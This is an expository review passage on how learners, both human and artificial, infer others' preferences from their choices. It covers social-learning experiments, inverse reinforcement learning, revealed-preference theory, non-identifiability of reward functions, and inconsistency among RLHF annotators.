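Perceived competence could also explain some of these results. Participants may have thought that both players wanted the same gems and that one was better at getting them. The instructions told them that the players were equally capable, but the researchers concede that a better design would separate the two explanations.

### Do people use groups, or just prefer their own?

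Experiment 2 in the 2025 paper tested the hidden-group model against ingroup bias. The 150 new participants collected items that varied in colour and shape, but only one of these features affected their score. They first played alone to learn their own reward function. Then they watched two grey players, Alex and Bob, and chose between hidden items. They followed the player who shared their taste in 414 of 600 choices (69%), well below the 87.5% in the earlier experiment.

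Next, the participants watched four players in shades of red or blue. The two colour groups tended to have opposite tastes, but nobody told the participants this. Finally, two new players appeared, George and Henry, one from each group. Participants saw which hidden item each of them picked before choosing for themselves, and could judge the two players only by their colour.

The researchers varied whether the groups' tastes differed on the feature that mattered to the participant or on the one that didn't, and whether the participant's own avatar was grey or had a group's colour. In the table, as in the paper, red stands for the group that shared the participant's taste. When the groups differed on the feature that didn't matter, red stands for the participant's own colour, or an arbitrary one if the participant was grey.

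| Groups' tastes | Participant's own colour | Paths that followed the red player |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Grey | 63 of 120 (53%) |
| Irrelevant | Red | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Relevant | Grey | 98 of 124 (79%) |
| Relevant | Red | 91 of 116 (78%) |
| Relevant | Blue | 83 of 120 (69%) |

When the groups were irrelevant, red participants could have copied others of their own colour without any disadvantage, but they showed no sign of doing so. When the groups were relevant, most people followed the like-minded group even if their own avatar had the other group's colour. Taylor-Davies and colleagues think the drop from 79% to 69% may show some reluctance to go against one's own label. With samples of this size, the drop could also be due to chance.

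Participants could have produced the same table with a much simpler rule, copying whichever group they had agreed with more often, without forming any view of what its members like. Experiment 3 tested this with 60 people. Red players now liked circles and yellow, blue players liked triangles and green, and every participant agreed with one group about colour and with the other about shape. Participants knew before each choice which feature the two hidden items differed in. They had seen more choices about colour than about shape, so anyone who was only counting agreements would have followed the group that shared their taste in colour, even when the items differed in shape.

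Participants tended to switch groups depending on whether colour or shape was at stake. Those with a grey avatar followed the group that shared their colour taste on 63 of 87 paths when colour mattered, and the group that shared their shape taste on 60 of 87 when shape did. The other participants had an avatar in the colour of the group that shared their shape taste. They followed that group on 68 of 90 paths when shape mattered, but went against it on only 55 of 90 when colour did, so the avatar's colour may have influenced them.

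Even this result doesn't require a model of anyone's reward function, because a participant could keep two tallies of agreement, one for colour and one for shape. Taylor-Davies and colleagues acknowledge this but regard the two tallies as a less explicit form of the same association between groups and preferences.

### When cues mislead

The participants had no history with red or blue players and saw clear evidence about each group, but people usually judge strangers by beliefs they formed long ago, often on poor evidence. Taylor-Davies and colleagues cite a study by Cunningham and others of how a demonstrator's gender affects whom people learn from. Adolescent boys favoured their own gender, while adults relied on cultural stereotypes about what men and women are good at. In a sense, the adults followed the hidden-group model, but they started from false beliefs about the groups.

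If the learner watches the individual, the harm should be short-lived. The odds that a stranger with a helmet likes lentils are about 2.4 to 1. Suppose the newcomer sees this person order steak, and that order is 2.7 times as likely from someone who prefers steak, as it was for the attentive diners at the start. The odds then fall to roughly even, and a second steak order makes them 3 to 1 against. But a newcomer who has dismissed everybody without a helmet has no reason to watch what they order, so a false belief about those people can last for years.

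Ingroup bias may still be a reasonable shortcut, because people in the same group often share tastes and inferring everyone's reward function takes a lot of effort. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that people might rely on the bias until it fails. They also expect it to be stronger in long-established groups than in groups based on avatar colour. Their experiments can't test either idea, since they used only two groups, which never changed or overlapped.

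### What two-year-olds understand

Children look for people who share their tastes by the age of two. In *Children Reason About Shared Preferences*, Fawcett and Markson (2010) tested 144 two-year-olds. Two women reacted to four pairs of toys, one always liking the fun toy and the other always liking the boring one. Each woman then brought out a bag that she said held her favourite toy from home, and the child could choose one bag. Of the children who faced this choice, 79% picked the bag of the woman who shared their taste, and 73% went on to pick her favourite book as well.

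The children don't seem to have picked her toy just because they liked her more. When neither woman knew what was in the containers, 60% picked her toy, and when both women said they disliked the contents, 46% did. Neither figure is reliably different from chance. In a second experiment, 24 children learned about the women's tastes in either food or television programmes. For a new item of the same kind, 88% chose the favourite of the woman who agreed with them, compared with 54% for an item of the other kind. Two-year-olds therefore seem to use a shared taste in toys as a guide to books, but not a shared taste in snacks as a guide to television, which is a sensible limit on copying a like-minded friend.

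It is less clear whether the children saw the woman who agreed with them as someone who shared their tastes or as someone who knew which toys were good. All but five of the 144 children preferred the fun toys, so a woman who agreed with one child also agreed with nearly all the others. Fawcett and Markson leave this question open. The same difficulty arises with the adults, who may have taken the like-minded player for the more competent one.

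Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, showed that a standard economic model of consumer choice can reproduce much of this behaviour. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, people choose by the Boltzmann rule, and the child uses Bayes' rule to infer their preferences from their choices. The model also accounts for an experiment by Kushnir and colleagues, in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs out of a box of toys. Three- and four-year-olds then had two chances to pick the kind of toy the squirrel liked. They picked the red disc 0.96 times on average if the box had held only red discs, 1.29 times if half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 times if only 18% were. The children were right to consider the proportions, because a squirrel that grabs toys at random gets five red discs about once in 32 tries from the half-and-half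 box, but only about once in 5,000 from the box with 18%.

The model fits the toy experiment less exactly, since the children's choices were more extreme than it predicts. It was also compared only with results that were already known, and several researchers who ran the original experiments helped write the paper. But the model offers an interesting explanation of how children come to look for matches.

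A child who believes that everyone has the same tastes has no reason to care whose tastes resemble their own. Repacholi and Gopnik had an adult show delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then hold out a hand and ask for some food. The 14-month-olds mostly offered crackers, which they liked themselves, and only 12.5% of their offers were broccoli. Among 18-month-olds, 69% of offers were broccoli. Lucas and colleagues compare two hypotheses that a child might hold, one with a single set of tastes for everyone and one with a separate set for each person. If a child has seen only a few choices, mostly by relatives with similar tastes, the single set explains them well enough and is more probable under Bayes' rule because it is simpler. As the child sees more choices that don't fit the single set, separate tastes become the more probable hypothesis. In terms of the uncertainty-relevance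 model, the child starts by treating σ_r as zero and has to learn that it isn't.

### Is it inference or habit?

People might behave in all these ways without thinking about anybody's tastes, if they merely repeat whatever has paid off. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that a person values an option by adding up its features, such as its colour and the share of other people who choose it, each multiplied by a weight. After every outcome the person adjusts the weights:

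new weight = old weight + α × (reward − expected value) × feature

where α is a learning rate. Somebody who does well whenever they go along with the majority ends up with a positive weight on what others choose, and somebody who does badly ends up with a negative one.

The researchers ran six experiments with a total of 1,941 people. In the first, 285 people chose 50 times between two colours, one of which gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they could see what others had supposedly picked. For some participants the majority favoured the better colour, and for the rest it favoured the worse one. Then everyone chose between two new colours that were equally likely to give a reward. On the first of these choices, 92% of the people who had seen a helpful majority followed the majority again, compared with 30% of the others. In another experiment, people who had learned from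 a helpful majority also moved further towards a stranger's estimate in an unrelated task, judging how many items were on a screen.

This mechanism could account for part of the gem experiments. Participants collected gems while getting to know the original players, and the gem that earned them the most was the one the like-minded player chose. A weight on "chosen by this player" would therefore have grown even if participants never thought about what the player wanted. The test with new players is harder to explain this way, because participants had only watched those players and had earned nothing by agreeing with them. In that test, 52 of 78 people chose the right player on one level and 41 on the next. Schultner and colleagues say that their model leaves out inferences about other people's preferences, and they suggest adding inverse reinforcement learning to cover them.

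Better evidence for inference comes from an experiment in which participants never saw a reward. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, scanned 43 people while they watched others play slot machines that dispensed food. The three machines gave the same three foods, but with different odds. Participants had already learned the food preferences of two players, one with tastes like theirs and one with quite different ones. They saw which machine each player chose but never which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing they would have to eat what one of their choices produced.

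Participants picked the best machine for themselves about equally often whichever player they had watched. With the unlike player, they could have partly succeeded by reversing the player's choices, so the researchers let the rival imitation model do this too. Inverse reinforcement learning still explained almost every participant's choices better. This kind of learner infers which foods each machine contains from the player's tastes and repeated choices, then ranks the machines by its own tastes. The two models differed most on a participant's second-choice machine, which simple reversal predicts badly. Learning from the unlike player was somewhat harder, though, and participants picked their worst machine more often after watching that player.

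The scans fit this picture. As participants watched, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much a machine was worth to the player given the player's tastes, whether or not the participant shared them. Collette and colleagues found no region that tracked the machine's worth to the participant at that moment. This need not conflict with Garvert and colleagues' idea of shared circuitry, since people know quite well which snacks they like, so they would have little uncertainty about their own tastes for another person's preferences to influence.

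A teacher can be useful without sharing the learner's tastes. If the newcomer knows that a diner hates lentils, but sees them order lentils instead of steak three nights running, that is strong evidence that the steak is bad. Similarity matters when the learner copies choices without working out the reasons for them, or when it is unsure of its own tastes.

Collette and colleagues' participants had an easier task than most learners because they learned the players' preferences before using them to learn about the machines. *Social Learning via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated learner that makes inferences about both the task and the demonstrator, even when some choices and rewards are missing. It can attribute beliefs about the environment to the demonstrator that differ from its own.

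### A machine that learns from others with different goals

In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) built an artificial learner for situations like driving, where a car can observe many human drivers whose destinations and preferred speeds differ from its own. The learner models each driver's reward as a list of features shared by all drivers, such as speed or distance to the car in front, multiplied by a list of weights specific to that driver, called the preference vector.

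The system uses each driver's behaviour to estimate the driver's preference vector and successor features, meaning how much of each feature the driver will accumulate by taking an action now and then carrying on as usual. Multiplying the successor features by anyone's preference weights gives the value of the driver's habits under those weights. Suppose one driver's habits yield 5 units of speed and 1 of comfort, and another's yield 2 of speed and 4 of comfort. For a car that weights speed at 0.2 and comfort at 1, the fast driver's habits are worth 2 and the slow driver's 4.4. At every step, the system calculates these values for each available action and each driver, does the same for the habits it has learned itself, and takes the action with the highest value.

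The system never checks whether other drivers resemble it, so it may follow one with quite different aims along a stretch of road where that driver's habits happen to suit it. If no other driver's habits are useful, its own will score highest, and it learns by trial and error like any other reinforcement learner.

Similarity comes back in the guarantee that Filos and colleagues prove. Compared with the best possible behaviour, the system loses at most

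2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × distance to the nearest teacher's preferences + error terms)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, φ_max is the largest size that the features can take, and the error terms cover mistakes in what the system has learned about features and habits. Only the nearest teacher matters. One like-minded driver in heavy traffic is enough, and a thousand others with strange tastes do not weaken the guarantee so long as the system models them accurately. The guarantee is loose, however. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 200. It also assumes that every teacher acts optimally for their own goals, which is the equal-competence assumption in a stronger form.

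Filos and colleagues compared the system with pure imitation and with ordinary reinforcement learning, which relies on trial and error alone, in a highway simulator. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, imitation learned fastest and the new system came close. When the other cars stood still in the road, imitation did very badly, while the new system did about as well as reinforcement learning. In the most realistic version, where drivers differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance, the new system beat every alternative. These results come from scripted drivers and three training runs per method, so they show that the approach can work, but not how well it would handle real traffic.

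The system also adapted quickly to new goals. In a grid of coloured coins, it needed one practice episode to reach a perfect score on combinations of likes and dislikes it had not trained on, while the imitation method it was compared with needed 100. It had to relearn only its own preference vector. Its own experience also helped it predict what others would do. Using that experience, it correctly predicted other drivers' actions at a roundabout about 95% of the time, compared with just over 80% for a system that only studied the drivers.

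Two things made the task easier than it would be for most AI systems. Every demonstration was labeled with its driver. Without those labels, the system would first have to work out which demonstrations reflect the same tastes, much as some systems cluster annotators. The system also received its own reward directly from the simulator, so it could value other drivers' habits by its own standards. An assistant that works for a user has no such signal and has to estimate the user's preference vector from what the user has chosen or said. Any mistake in that estimate will lead it to learn from the wrong people.

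## Do observed choices reveal what people want?

The learners described so far all infer tastes from choices. Economists have argued about that step since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to remove utility from economics, mainly because nobody seemed able to measure it. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to build the theory of consumer demand on observable choices alone. He required only that the choices be consistent. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who picks steak when lentils are available must never pick lentils from another menu that has both.

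In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of this axiom has the same implications for demand as assuming that people maximise a utility function. Economists later worked out how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, even though their original aim was to do without utility.

Some economists and philosophers hold that a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, so choices reveal preferences by definition. Beck notes that an economist who holds this view can still use "prefer" in its ordinary sense, such as when telling a waiter she prefers red wine, as long as she remembers that she uses the word differently at work. The view is attractive because it removes the need to infer preferences from choices, an inference that could go wrong. But a learner usually wants to know a person's tastes to predict what they would choose in new circumstances.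 If that prediction depends on more than past choices, the learner still has to make an uncertain inference, and the definition only hides it.

### What else goes into a choice

The best-known complication is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck borrows an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will be wrong about what Sam does next time. Hausman (2000) argues in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* that the notion of revealed preference "is unclear and should be abandoned". Critics also object that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it. If preferring vegetarian food just means choosing it, then "she chose the falafel because she prefers vegetarian food" means only that she chose it because she chose it. The philosopher Francesco Guala proposes that preferences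 are dispositions that depend on beliefs, so the same preference can lead to different choices when a person's beliefs change.

People's choices also depend on which other options are available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erna is a dinner guest who can have either the last apple in the bowl or nothing. She politely takes nothing. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. A Boltzmann-rational model can't represent this, because its odds of picking the apple over nothing depend only on the rewards of those two options. A learner using this model that saw Erna face each bowl equally often would conclude that she is indifferent to apples, when in fact she likes them but dislikes taking the last piece of fruit.

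People also choose with others in mind. Amartya Sen, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), distinguished sympathy from commitment. Your concern about other people being tortured is sympathy if the thought of it makes you feel ill, and commitment if it doesn't make you any worse off but you think torture is wrong and would act to stop it. Commitment, Sen wrote, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". One diner might order lentils because the thought of slaughter spoils the taste of steak, and another because he thinks killing cattle is wrong, although he would enjoy the steak more. An AI system that chooses dinner for the second diner needs to know whether to please him or act on his principles, and it can't learn that from his order.

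Defenders of revealed preference can answer all of these examples by describing the options in more detail. Beck discusses a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which someone drinks coffee one day but tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices are consistent if the options are "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before an important meeting". Likewise, Erna chose between nothing and "the last apple". But if every occasion counts as a new option, no set of choices can be inconsistent, and past choices can't help predict future ones. Someone has to decide which details matter, because the choices alone don't determine that.

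### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and limits. A policy π describes what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so it would gain nothing from watching for longer.

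Suppose a diner always orders lentils if he books his meal in advance and steak if he decides at the table. There are several ways to explain this:

| What the diner wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| In each situation, 1 for the dish he in fact orders and 0 for the rest | He picks the dish with the highest reward |
| In each situation, −1 for the dish he in fact orders and 0 for the rest | He picks the dish with the lowest reward |
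| 0 for every dish | He orders lentils in advance and steak at the table, whatever he wants |
| Lentils more than steak | He plans well in advance but gives in to temptation at the table |

The first diner is perfectly rational, the second is perfectly anti-rational, and the third acts without regard to reward. Most people would find the last explanation the most sensible. But all four explanations predict the same order in every situation, so we can't determine which is correct by observing what the diner orders.

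A planner that ignores reward is compatible with any reward function, so one could equally claim that the diner actually wants fish. More generally, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Ng and Russell had already noted that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, but they assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Under that assumption, a learner can reduce the ambiguity by watching the person in more environments. This doesn't work if the learner must also work out how rational the person is.

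Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how harmful this ignorance could be in terms of regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. If an AI system knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. They show that favoring simplicity leads the learner to the wrong explanations.

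Applying the diner's planner to his reward function produces his behaviour, so a program that describes both can't be much shorter than the shortest description of his behaviour alone. The first three explanations in the table come very close to this minimum, because each needs only a list of what the diner does and a line specifying that he wants exactly that, wants to avoid it, or wants nothing.

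The fourth explanation needs more detail because it has to include how much the diner prefers lentils and how strongly steak tempts him at the table. Both could vary somewhat without changing any of his orders. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects how much they will pay for something. A full account of a person's biases would have to specify exactly how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both within and between cultures, about what counts as irrational, so a sensible explanation contains many judgements that aren't in the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue from this that sensible explanations are more complex than degenerate ones, though they offer this only as a conjecture.

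They do prove that simplicity can't be used to tell a reward function from its negative. If you take any explanation, however sensible, and both reverse the sign of its reward function and make its planner do the opposite, the two changes cancel out. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and is at most a few characters longer. So simplicity gives no reason to think that the diner likes lentils rather than hates them and always fails to avoid them. An AI system that got this wrong would try to bring about whatever people most want to avoid.

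The proof depends on a programming language in which basic operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes one character and all the others take millions, but they would already have to know which explanation was the sensible one.

Nobody seriously believes in the anti-rational diner. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that our reason for rejecting him comes from our assumptions about people, not from the data. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which reward functions are plausible. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions, and an AI system would need them too.

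Boltzmann-rational choice is a normative assumption of this kind. It rules out the anti-rational diner by assuming that people choose better options more often. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is too strong because it treats every mistake as random. They hope researchers can find weaker assumptions that still let a learner work out the rest from data.

Asking the diner what he wants does not avoid the problem, because his answer is one more piece of behaviour. The anti-rational diner would say that he loves lentils. To learn from the answer, the system has to assume that the diner is honest and knows what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

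Another idea is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory, which would make them optimal in the conditions people evolved in. This would give the learner a principled account of the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the details seem extremely hard to work out, and that the approach wrongly assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Assuming a particular bias

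A learner can make progress if it knows what sort of mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann credit Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman with a method that infers a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or discounting the future too steeply.

The formula for patience, R / (1 + K × D), shows how this could work for the diner. Suppose steak gives him 6 units of pleasure at once, lentils give him 10 units of feeling well a day later, and K is 1 per day. At the table, steak is worth 6 and lentils 10/2 = 5, so he orders steak. Three days earlier, steak is worth 6/4 = 1.5 and lentils 10/5 = 2, so he books lentils. One reward function and one bias explain both choices. A learner that attributed his inconsistency to random error would conclude that he hardly cares which he gets.

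But this only works because the learner treats impatience as a bias. Moutoussis and colleagues used the same formula but treated a person's discount rate as a taste. If they are right, the diner at the table is getting what he wants, and it is less clear that an AI system should hold him to the lentils. Observing more orders would let the learner estimate K more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether K is a taste or a bias.

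A list of known biases is also bound to be incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a more flexible method, which starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and then adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic errors. This method needs fewer detailed assumptions, but it still assumes that people are roughly rational.

### Watching people in different environments

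Even if a person is known to be rational, their behaviour in one environment leaves a lot open. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) set out exactly how much. Suppose an expert follows a long-run version of Boltzmann-rational choice with a known β. Then every reward function that fits their behaviour has the form

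r(s, a) = (1/β) × log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s′|s, a) × v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that this leads to situation s′, and γ is the discount factor. The function v can be anything. The expert receives v(s) in the current situation and loses the discounted v(s′) in the next. Over time these amounts cancel out, except for the first, which no choice can affect. The learner therefore has one unknown number, v(s), for every situation.

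A second expert in a different environment can remove this freedom. The same action leads to different situations in the two environments, so deposits that cancel out in one usually don't in the other. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test, based on the rank of a matrix built from the two environments. If the environments pass this test, the learner can recover the reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect anyone's choices. They confirmed this in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where one expert's moves were random 40% of the time and the other's 20%. Recovery also worked with two experts in the same grid who had different discount factors.

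This result requires the learner to know how the experts choose. If it doesn't, Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal still applies. An anti-rational expert with the negative reward function behaves exactly like a rational expert with the original one in every environment, so observing more environments would not help the learner tell them apart.

The experts must also share the same reward function, which means σ_r has to be 0 in the uncertainty-relevance model. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead watch a single expert whose environment changes, which avoids assuming that two people have the same tastes but requires that one person's tastes stay the same.

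Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the reward function if the environment has a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. If diners have no say over the music in a restaurant, their orders can't fully reveal how much they enjoy it. Often this doesn't matter. In a simulated grid with wind, the researchers couldn't recover the reward function, but after watching four experts under different winds they could still work out the best behaviour for any other wind. The missing information would matter more if an AI system managed the restaurant, because the system could choose the music.

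The learner can sometimes get around this by assuming more about the reward function. In a simulated model of a company's investments, Rolland and colleagues recovered the exact reward function once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, existing capital and new investment.

### Separating self-interest from concern for others

Sen's diner might order lentils for his own sake or for someone else's. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that a learner can sometimes tell the difference by watching the same people in different company. In their model, an agent in a group of n maximises

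own reward + λ/(n − 1) × sum of the others' own rewards

where λ is the agent's altruism. It is 0 for someone who is purely selfish, 1 for someone who cares about the others' average reward as much as their own, and negative for someone who wants to harm them.

Suppose Ana chooses a starter to share with one other person. Ben values olives 2 units more than bread, and Cam values them 2 units less. With β = 1, Ana orders olives 82% of the time with Ben and 38% of the time with Cam. By the Bradley–Terry formula, olives are worth 1.5 units more than bread to her with Ben and 0.5 units less with Cam. If a is her own taste for olives over bread and λ is the weight she gives her companion's pleasure relative to her own, then a + 2λ = 1.5 and a − 2λ = −0.5. Solving these gives a = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, so she mildly prefers olives and gives her companion's pleasure half as much weight as her own. If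 the learner had seen her only with Ben, it could not have ruled out that she was selfish and valued olives 1.5 units more than bread.

In this example, the learner already knows what Ben and Cam like. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that a learner can work out everyone's tastes and altruism together if it sees each person in two groups that behave differently enough. This requires only one more person than a single group contains.

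They tested the idea on simulated agents, measuring errors on a scale where 1 is as bad as random guessing. In randomly generated three-player games, their best method's error in estimating altruism was 0.02 with data from several groups and 0.35 with data from only one. They then simulated a kitchen in which three slightly hostile cooks worked in pairs, and used what each method had learned to build an AI partner that the researchers could make as kind or unkind as they wished. With their method, making the partner kinder left the cook better off. With a rival method that used data from a single group, making the partner kinder didn't help the cook and sometimes made things worse, because the method's estimate of what the cook wanted was wrong.

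The learner again needs an assumption about how people choose. Villin and Dimitrakakis's preferred method doesn't require the Boltzmann formula, but it assumes that agents choose almost as well as they could, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their measure of how close agents come to this captures human irrationality. They also assume that each agent knows what the others like and is equally kind to all of them. The model addresses only part of Sen's problem. It can separate Ana's taste for olives from her concern for Ben, but it can't determine whether that concern is sympathy or commitment. It may also fail to capture Erna's rule against taking the last apple, because that rule might not depend on how much anyone else wants it.

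### Is there a taste to reveal?

The discussion so far has assumed that people have a reward function to find. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption for the annotators whose judgements train AI systems. They argue that developers have put great effort into combining people's preferences without first checking that annotators' answers express preferences.

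In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on some issues were barely related. He concluded that many of them had answered without having an opinion. Later researchers found that far fewer people give an opinion when a survey lets them say "I don't know". Psychologists have found that people may choose one option over another but then rate the other higher, and that they respond differently to a 90% survival rate than to a 10% mortality rate. Many psychologists infer that people often form a preference when asked for one, based on whatever considerations come to mind.

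Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Drop it or give it little weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, which depends on wording and context | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
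| Measurement artefact | The annotator misreads the task or means something else by its terms | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though it may not be fully settled | Train on it, and preserve real disagreement |

One proposal is to ask each annotator the same question more than once, both in identical words and reworded. Different answers to the identical question suggest a non-attitude, while answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. But this method misses some problems, such as annotators interpreting a question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently even though they are answering different questions.

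### The consistency tests

Ghafouri and colleagues ran these tests on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people had scored chatbots' replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators had scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, from 0 to 100. The researchers paired similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were.

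The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. In a robustness check with a much larger pool of pairs, the rate was 55%. The researchers matched pairs by how similar their prompts were, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the main analysis also had identical replies. An annotator who scores different replies differently may still be consistent.

Better evidence comes from 44 cases in which an annotator scored identical replies from the same model to the same prompt, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because they could see no reason to feel strongly about the reply either way. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, an annotator gave scores of 87 and then 54 to an evasive answer about whether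 Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or unhelpful. Four cases were artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that repeated the prompt, and only one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled preference.

These cases show that annotators can be very inconsistent. They don't show how often this happens, since the researchers selected the cases for inconsistency, and they don't show why it happens. Ghafouri and colleagues classified every inconsistency about a greeting or other pleasantry as a non-attitude, and they take this as support for their categories. But one of their main reasons for classifying something as a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about it, so the result is close to true by definition.

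The person who scored the greeting may also have consistently thought it was fine without having a stable idea of what number "fine" should be. Developers who use RLHF usually ask for comparisons, which avoid this difficulty because the same annotator might prefer the greeting to an insult every time.

The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts. Three pairs were meant to make the same request in different words, but annotators' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but annotators scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 31 of 392 cases. A single researcher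 decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, and with so few pairs, one doubtful decision could change the results substantially.

### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average scores by 13.2 points. If so, developers who train on everyone's answers get a noticeably more permissive standard of harm than they would from the most consistent people's answers.

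The 13.2 points is the gap in average harm scores between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher scores, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. For the verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% may combine the two, since 28 prompts would be 18.6% of about 150. In that case, removing the inconsistent annotators changes about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably also change some verdicts near the threshold.

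A more serious problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency here. They didn't use repeated questions. They grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of an annotator's scores within a theme / variance of their scores for random sets of prompts

A value of 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Most annotators were below 1, and they didn't form clearly separate groups of good and bad annotators.

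But prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. Suppose two annotators' scores vary equally across random prompts, and both rate five prompts about cruelty to animals, from mild to extreme. The first gives every prompt 90. The second gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and would give the same scores next month. The second annotator counts as less consistent because their scores vary more within the theme, and is also more permissive, with an average of 60. This could produce the link between inconsistency and permissiveness that Ghafouri and colleagues found, even if no annotator was unsure. Filtering would then remove the people who draw the finest distinctions. Judging whether that would be an improvement requires a view about which annotators judge harm correctly, which is another of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions.

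Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models. They found that age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't solve the problem by hiring for those traits.

### No preference, or an uncertain one?

A person who answers inconsistently may still have a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. They also concede that a person with no view and a person with a very unstable one can give identical answers. The person with the unstable view fits the uncertain-taste model, in which someone's taste varies from one choice to the next.

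An easier choice should make it possible to distinguish someone who has a preference from someone who doesn't. The person in the earlier example, who usually waited for £10 in 30 days instead of taking £5 now, would almost always wait if the later sum were £100, while someone with no preference would still choose at random.

PluriHarms offers a little evidence of this kind. Two of its prompts were harmless questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs, and 89% of annotators scored the two within 15 points of each other. Only 63% did so for two questions about reverse-engineering software, and 58% for the reactor prompts. Annotators were more consistent when the answer was obvious, as one would expect if they had real but uncertain views. The PRISM greeting is evidence against this, since it was about as easy to judge as a reply can be.

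The reactor prompts suggest a third possibility. An annotator who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor can't tell how dangerous either request is, and may go by how alarming the words sound. That person may have firm views about nuclear accidents but is unsure of the facts. A learner that treats their scores as evidence of weak or missing values makes the same mistake as someone who thinks Sam likes wasabi.

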